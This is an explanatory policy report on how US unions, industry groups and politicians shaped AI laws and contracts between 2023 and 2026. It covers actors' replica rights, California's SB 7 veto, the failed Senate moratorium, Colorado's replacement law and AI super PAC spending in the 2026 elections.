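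Tennessee's ELVIS Act, adopted in March 2024 to protect people's voices from AI imitation, had a different source. The music industry led the campaign for it, prompted by fake songs in the voices of famous artists. Some states would therefore probably have regulated replicas without any strike. They would have been less likely to regulate the details of employment contracts, which had little to do with fake songs.

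Studios also had less reason to fight AB 2602 than most employers have to fight a labour bill. Their union contracts already bound them to similar terms, and the law extended those terms to competitors that did not use union labour. Contract terms may spread most easily this way, because the companies that would otherwise lobby hardest against them already have to follow them.

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make platforms remove unauthorised ones. Senators published a draft in October 2023, during the actors' strike, introduced the bill in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025. Its supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the film studios' trade association, the large record companies, YouTube and OpenAI.

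Congress has not passed the bill, even though employers and the union both support it. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms would remove lawful parody and commentary to avoid liability. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act over a similar objection, but that act dealt with sexual images, and few legislators wanted to be seen opposing it. The bill is also less urgent for studios and actors now that they have contracts and several states have acted.

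The union has also influenced OpenAI, which never signed a contract. When OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in autumn 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, and that October it issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and the big talent agencies. The union was one cause among several, since the agencies and the press had also complained. Without a contract with the performers, OpenAI can reverse the change.

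### The bill on automated managers

SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, suggests how far unions can get when employers have not already agreed. The California Labor Federation, which represents unions across the state, sponsored the bill in 2025. Employers would have had to tell workers when they used automated systems to decide hiring, discipline, pay or similar matters. They could not have relied on software alone to discipline or fire someone, and a human would have had to review the decision.

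Both chambers passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He agreed that workers needed protection, but objected that it imposed "unfocused" notification duties even on businesses using harmless tools. He also wanted to see first whether new state privacy regulations would deal with the problem. The state's chamber of commerce and many other business groups had opposed the bill.

AB 2602 and SB 7 went to the same governor in the same state, both with union support, but they differed in which employers would bear the costs. AB 2602 affected a few industries whose largest employers already followed similar rules. SB 7 would have applied to nearly every employer in California, most of which had no union contract on automated decisions. Newsom had also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024, both backed by the Teamsters, that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks.

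Newsom may still have meant what he wrote. A duty to notify workers about every tool that influences a decision is broader than a rule on replicas, and a narrower SB 7 might have become law. But legislators had already narrowed the bill considerably before passing it, and that didn't change its opponents' minds.

### Dockworkers

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won some of the strongest limits on automation of any American union with only a three-day strike. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work on 1 October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They returned on 3 October after employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years, and the two sides left automation for further talks.

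Members approved the final contract in February 2025 with almost 99% in favour, and it runs until September 2030. It keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers can introduce some semi-automated cranes, but must add workers when they do. The contract goes much further than the actors' deal, which allows replicas of actors who consent.

The strike deserves less credit for the automation terms than it seems to. The ban on full automation dates from the previous contract, of 2018, and the employers settled the new terms in January 2025, a week before a second strike deadline. President-elect Trump had publicly taken the union's side on automation a month earlier. The threat of another strike is still the best explanation for the settlement, because a closed port costs employers and their customers money within hours, while a film studio can operate for months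 on what it has already made.

West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted automation in its 2008 contract in exchange for other benefits. Several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach now run largely automated equipment. Bargaining power alone doesn't determine whether a union keeps automation out, since the union can instead use that power to get good terms for accepting it.

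No state has passed a ban on port automation like the one in the East Coast contract, perhaps because that contract already covers nearly all the relevant workers.

### Who can use this route

Sceptics argue that Hollywood and the ports are special cases. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, while nearly all the actors and writers on major studio productions do. Audiences notice when a star is missing, and ships can't wait long for a crane operator. The writers' contract also happened to expire just after ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject. Call centre workers with no union and easily replaced skills have none of these advantages, although AI may threaten their jobs sooner.

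The evidence supports most of this objection, but scarce skills matter less than a union's ability to stop the business. In November 2023 the Culinary Workers Union, which represents cooks, cleaners and servers in Las Vegas, reached contracts with the big casino companies shortly before a strike deadline. The contracts give workers $2,000 for each year of service if new technology eliminates their jobs. Few of the union's members have scarce skills, but they all work for a handful of employers, and the union can close a hotel.

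Timing is a harder problem for unions. Most union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so a union has its full bargaining power only when its contract expires. The writers' and actors' contracts now run until 2030. The actors can still bargain over each synthetic performer, but neither union can easily renegotiate its general AI terms for four years, even though AI models are outdated after one. The studios wanted stability, and the unions gave up flexibility whose value is hard to estimate in a negotiation.

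The laws that result from this route can also protect people with no union. California's AB 2602, for example, benefits unrepresented performers when contracts cover digital replicas of them. The veto of SB 7 suggests that such protection is harder to extend to the larger group of workers whom software hires, monitors and dismisses, and whose employers have conceded nothing.

### How far the contracts and laws have got

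By early December 2026, the cases stood as follows.

| Case | Furthest stage reached | Strength of attribution to labour organising |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' AI terms of 2023 and 2026 | In force, with no public arbitration ruling | Strong for the 2023 strike, moderate for the notice on training licences |
| Actors' terms on replicas and synthetic performers | In force, with consent for dubbing to follow in July 2027 | Strong for the content, moderate for the strike's share, because studios say they had already offered some consent rights |
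| Video game performers' AI terms | In force | Strong, because AI was the main issue left |
| Politico's AI clauses | Enforced by an arbitrator | Strong |
| California's AB 2602 | In force | Strong for the sponsor and the wording |
| California's AB 1836 | In force | Moderate, because it extends an older law |
| New York's and Illinois's laws on replica contracts | In force | Moderate to strong, because they resemble the union's terms |
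| New York's disclosure law for advertisements | In force | Strong for the definition |
| NO FAKES Act | Proposed | Moderate for the union, shared with the music industry |
| California's SB 7 | Blocked by veto after passing both chambers | Strong for unions in getting it passed, moderate for business opposition in the veto |
| East Coast dockworkers' automation terms | In force until 2030 | Strong for the union, moderate for the 2024 strike itself |

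## Efforts to block or undo AI laws in the United States

A state AI law can be weakened or undone at any time, whereas a union contract protects its AI terms until it expires. The legislature that passed the law can delay, narrow or repeal it, a court can stop the state from enforcing it, and Congress can override it with a federal statute. If opponents undo a law before anyone has to comply with it, passing it has changed very little.

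People who want to block a rule need a decision-maker with the legal power to stop it, a campaign that changes what that decision-maker does, and a way to keep supporters from bringing the rule back. This last part is often the hardest. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, but signed a related bill, SB 53, a year later. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to block or undo them through Congress, the White House, the courts, state legislatures and the 2026 elections.

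### The moratorium in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Republicans put the moratorium in this bill because the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. The Senate version of 5 June tied the moratorium to $500 million in new federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

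The moratorium's supporters had excellent access to policymakers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

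In the last days of June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal lasted about a day, and by the evening of 30 June she was leading an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it at around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The vote was 99 to 1, and Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

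The margin overstates the opposition. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove the clause. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had already criticised the moratorium. Once the clause was certain to be removed, other Republicans had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted against it. Anyone claiming credit therefore needs evidence that they influenced one of the first few Republicans.

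| Opponents | What they did | Evidence of an effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | 40 of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress | Moderate, because Republican critics made the same argument about states' powers |
| Republican governors | 17 signed a letter a few days before the vote | Moderate, from the timing and their standing in the senators' own party |
| State legislators | Members from every state signed a letter | Moderate to strong, because Blackburn mentioned them when she explained her vote |
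| Child safety groups and parents | Lobbied against both the moratorium and the compromise | Strong for Blackburn, who gave children's safety as a reason |
| Musicians | Defended Tennessee's law against AI imitations of people's voices | Strong for Blackburn, because her deal with Cruz tried to exempt such laws |
| Unions | Lobbied against the moratorium | Weak, because their closest allies were Democrats who already opposed it |

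Blackburn's reversal is the best evidence because she rejected her own compromise. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes her saying that she had worked with state legislators and parents, and her statement also mentioned Tennessee's creative community. Opponents had attacked the compromise as soon as it appeared. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports their argument that it would still limit states' ability to protect consumers while there was no comprehensive federal law. Blackburn also had a personal reason to side with Tennessee, since she announced in August that she was running for governor.

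Many groups claimed credit for the vote. The Consumer Federation of America wrote in its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) that its members had called their senators. This is evidence only of effort, as are most of the other groups' claims. The coalition has a stronger claim to have influenced the vote than any single member, because the House had already passed the moratorium and the companies behind it were among the richest in the world.

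The vote kept nearly 100 state AI laws in force, by Reason's count. Later in 2025, Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but that effort also failed.

### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), that directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot void a state statute. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a federal rule authorised by Congress can do that, so the order's effect depends on what officials can achieve with their existing powers.

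| What the order told officials to do | What it had legally achieved |
|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Joined xAI's suit against Colorado, which replaced its law before any ruling |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state laws and put conditions on some broadband money | A threat to states' funding, with its legality in doubt |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state rules that alter AI models' truthful answers | A proposed statement in July 2026, which does not bind the courts |
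| White House advisers: draft a federal law that overrides state ones | A draft framework in March 2026, with no statute |

Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, warned when the order came out that it would face legal hurdles. The order's funding threat is probably its weakest part legally. The US Constitution gives Congress control of spending, and an agency generally needs Congress's authority to attach a new condition to a grant. In June 2025 the Senate considered tying broadband money to a pause on state AI laws, then removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. A state that lost money could cite that history in court. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* described the legal uncertainty as "clouding" the broadband programme six months later.

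The FTC argues that a state law against discriminatory results could conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The state law might force a developer to make its model's answers less accurate. The developer would then be deceiving its users, so it could not obey both laws, and federal law would prevail. The order asked for such a statement within 90 days, but the FTC published its proposal in July, about four months late.

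The argument works only if a state law requires false answers, and a company can usually reduce discrimination in hiring software without lying. The FTC Act has no clause overriding state consumer law, and states have enforced their own bans on deception alongside it for decades. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, though a company could still quote the FTC's statement in a lawsuit, and a judge might find it persuasive.

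The order may have had more political than legal effect. In early 2026 the White House told Utah's Republican legislators that it opposed a bill requiring AI developers to publish safety plans, and the bill did not pass. New York and Illinois, both run by Democrats, adopted their frontier AI laws after the order. These few cases suggest that the pressure works on politicians who want the president's goodwill. They do not show how many bills legislators decided not to introduce.

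### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado is the hardest case to judge because its AI law lost most of its force without anyone striking it down. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. It applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, or another important service. Developers and the businesses that used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

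Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the law in spring 2025. Polis called them back that August for a special session, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on its agenda. Talks broke down over how to divide liability between the makers of AI systems and the businesses using them, so legislators only delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing among other things that it violated the right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case later that month and said the law denied people equal treatment because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On 14 May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace the original.

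| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | Removed, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Internal checks | Risk management programme and regular impact assessments | Removed, with duties to keep records and share technical documents |
| Notice that software is involved | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of wrong data and a human review | Kept in similar form |
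| Start date | February 2026, later moved to June 2026 | January 2027 |

Legislators would probably have voted on a replacement that spring even if nobody had sued. A working group that Polis had convened published the outline of the new law in March, about three weeks before xAI sued, and the outline already left out the duty of care and the impact assessments. Legislators also had a deadline, because their session ended in mid-May and the old law would have taken effect on 30 June. The Justice Department could still reasonably present the replacement as a win.

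The extent of the cuts is also evidence against the suit as the main cause. Legislators could have met the Justice Department's objection by deleting the diversity exemption, but they removed the whole duty to prevent discrimination and the paperwork that went with it. xAI's broader free speech claim might explain more of the cuts, but it does not explain the March outline.

Federal pressure may still have mattered before the suit. The December order had criticised Colorado's law by name, so the working group knew that a federal challenge was likely. The suit also weakened the law's supporters in the negotiations. Their best threat was that the 2024 law would take effect if talks failed, which the pending case made uncertain.

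Industry lobbying fits the cuts better. Business groups and technology companies had complained since 2024 about the cost of assessments and the risk of liability, and those are the parts that were cut. Lobbying fits the timing less well, because the same groups pressed just as hard in 2025 and failed to get a rewrite. Something else had to change between August 2025 and May 2026. The approaching start date, the working group and the federal threat could each have made the difference.

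The governor's doubts are the best-documented cause. When Polis signed the 2024 law, he published a statement expressing reservations. He objected that the law would penalise discriminatory results regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. Two years later, they removed the duty he had criticised, working from the proposals of a group he had set up. His statement came before the suit and the executive order, so neither could have prompted his objections.

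Polis's views were not independent of the lobbying, though, since companies had asked him to veto the 2024 law and he repeated some of their concerns when he signed it. The governor and business together seem to have determined the content of the replacement, while the lawsuit seems to have made a deal more urgent for the other side. Without the suit, Colorado would probably have adopted much the same law in the same month.

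The case also suggests that laws covering many kinds of businesses are the easiest to undo. Colorado's would have bound thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, many of whom had never thought of themselves as AI companies. California's vetoed SB 7 had the same problem, while the state's SB 53 binds only a handful of developers.

Supporters of the 2024 law saved some of its protections. From January, people in Colorado who are refused a job or a loan with the help of such software will have a right to an explanation and a human review, which people in most states lack. The original law was never enforced, although some companies may have started preparing for it.

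### Money in the 2026 elections

Congress and the state legislatures will keep reconsidering AI laws, so the industry's donors also tried to influence who sits in them. They gave to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money pays for advertising, a form of public discourse, but the donors' aim is to select or frighten the legislators who will write AI laws.

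*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI political committees spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

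Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a committee the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The method is to build a very large fund, punish candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This can work without changing many election results, because some legislators will avoid voting for an AI law if they believe it will bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

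The largest test was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

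Leading the Future could tell other legislators that it had beaten the author of a state AI law. But the seat went to another candidate who favours AI safety rules, so the committee may have gained no vote in Congress. The attack also gave Bores national publicity and drew nearly twice as much money to his side. He might have lost even without the attack, since he was running against other well-known Democrats in a crowded field.

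After June the networks spent far less. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The results below come mostly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.1 million for Darline Graham, or $4.8 million by Stan's figure | Graham lost |
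| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
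| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline." The losses in the table don't show that AI money repels voters, because most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Stan notes that most Republicans lost whichever AI network had backed them. The candidates might have done just as badly with no AI money.

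Win rates can overstate a group's influence. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Counting safe wins has the same flaw as relying on a high preference attainment score, because it credits the donor with results that would have happened anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, so any win rate it reports will also need to be split into safe and competitive races.

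Sam Altman, whose colleague Greg Brockman is among Leading the Future's biggest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This admission went against the interest of OpenAI's leadership, but it also let Altman distance the company from an unpopular campaign. Congress did not pass a law overriding state AI laws in the year the committees spent their $79 million. The money may still affect votes in 2027, especially among winners in safe seats who are grateful to the committees for paying for their advertisements.

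On the same day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Local opponents won those votes with far less money than the committees had.

### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

Federal pre-emption can be a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the federal rule, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed. The 2025 moratorium would have imposed a ceiling with almost no federal regulation. Its failure convinced some supporters that they would have to offer real regulation in return for pre-emption. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

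Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill, according to LawAI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. In June 2026 they published a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years and require developers of advanced models to be transparent and accept outside audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports critics' objection that the draft replaced minimum standards set by the states with a federal maximum. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

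Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more focused version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would require companies that spend heavily on AI research and development to disclose their safety practices and undergo independent assessment. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised its "clear, uniform" standards and contrasted them with a patchwork of fifty state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

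In November the proposal shifted towards a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Illinois could keep its annual audits and New York its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while developers would face new duties in states that have no such law. Companies that wanted one national rulebook would get an additional set of rules instead, so the bill may lose some of their support.

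The elections that month are probably only part of the explanation, because they strengthened an objection that the sponsors would have had to meet anyway. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats who expect to control the House in January have little reason to give up state laws in December. But critics had been asking since June for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and Senate Democrats could already block a federal limit on state laws, because ordinary bills need 60 Senate votes.

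The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first. Its supporters could reintroduce it, and WilmerHale expects AI to be near the top of the agenda. However, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI law must survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will be about 30 votes short in the House and 12 short in the Senate.

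A federal bill to cancel state AI laws would have to pass a Democratic House, and a strict federal law would have to get past Trump. For the next two years, each side can block the other's version more easily than it can pass its own, so Congress will probably leave the laws in California, New York and Illinois in place. Courts and the states' own legislatures can still undo them, as Colorado's legislature did with its law.

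| Attempt | Furthest stage reached by early December 2026 | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Blocked in the Senate after passing the House | Strong for the coalition, strong for parents and musicians in Blackburn's reversal, weak for unions |
| Executive order of December 2025 | In force as an instruction to officials, with no power to void state laws | Moderate for pressure on Republican states, weak for the content of Colorado's new law |
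| FTC statement | Proposed | Strong for the order as its source |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Delayed, then replaced before it took effect | Strong for the governor's doubts, moderate to strong for industry lobbying, weak to moderate for the lawsuit |
| Election spending by AI committees | No policy outcome | Weak, because a national swing explains most results |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Moderate for the election and for critics of pre-emption in the move to a federal minimum |
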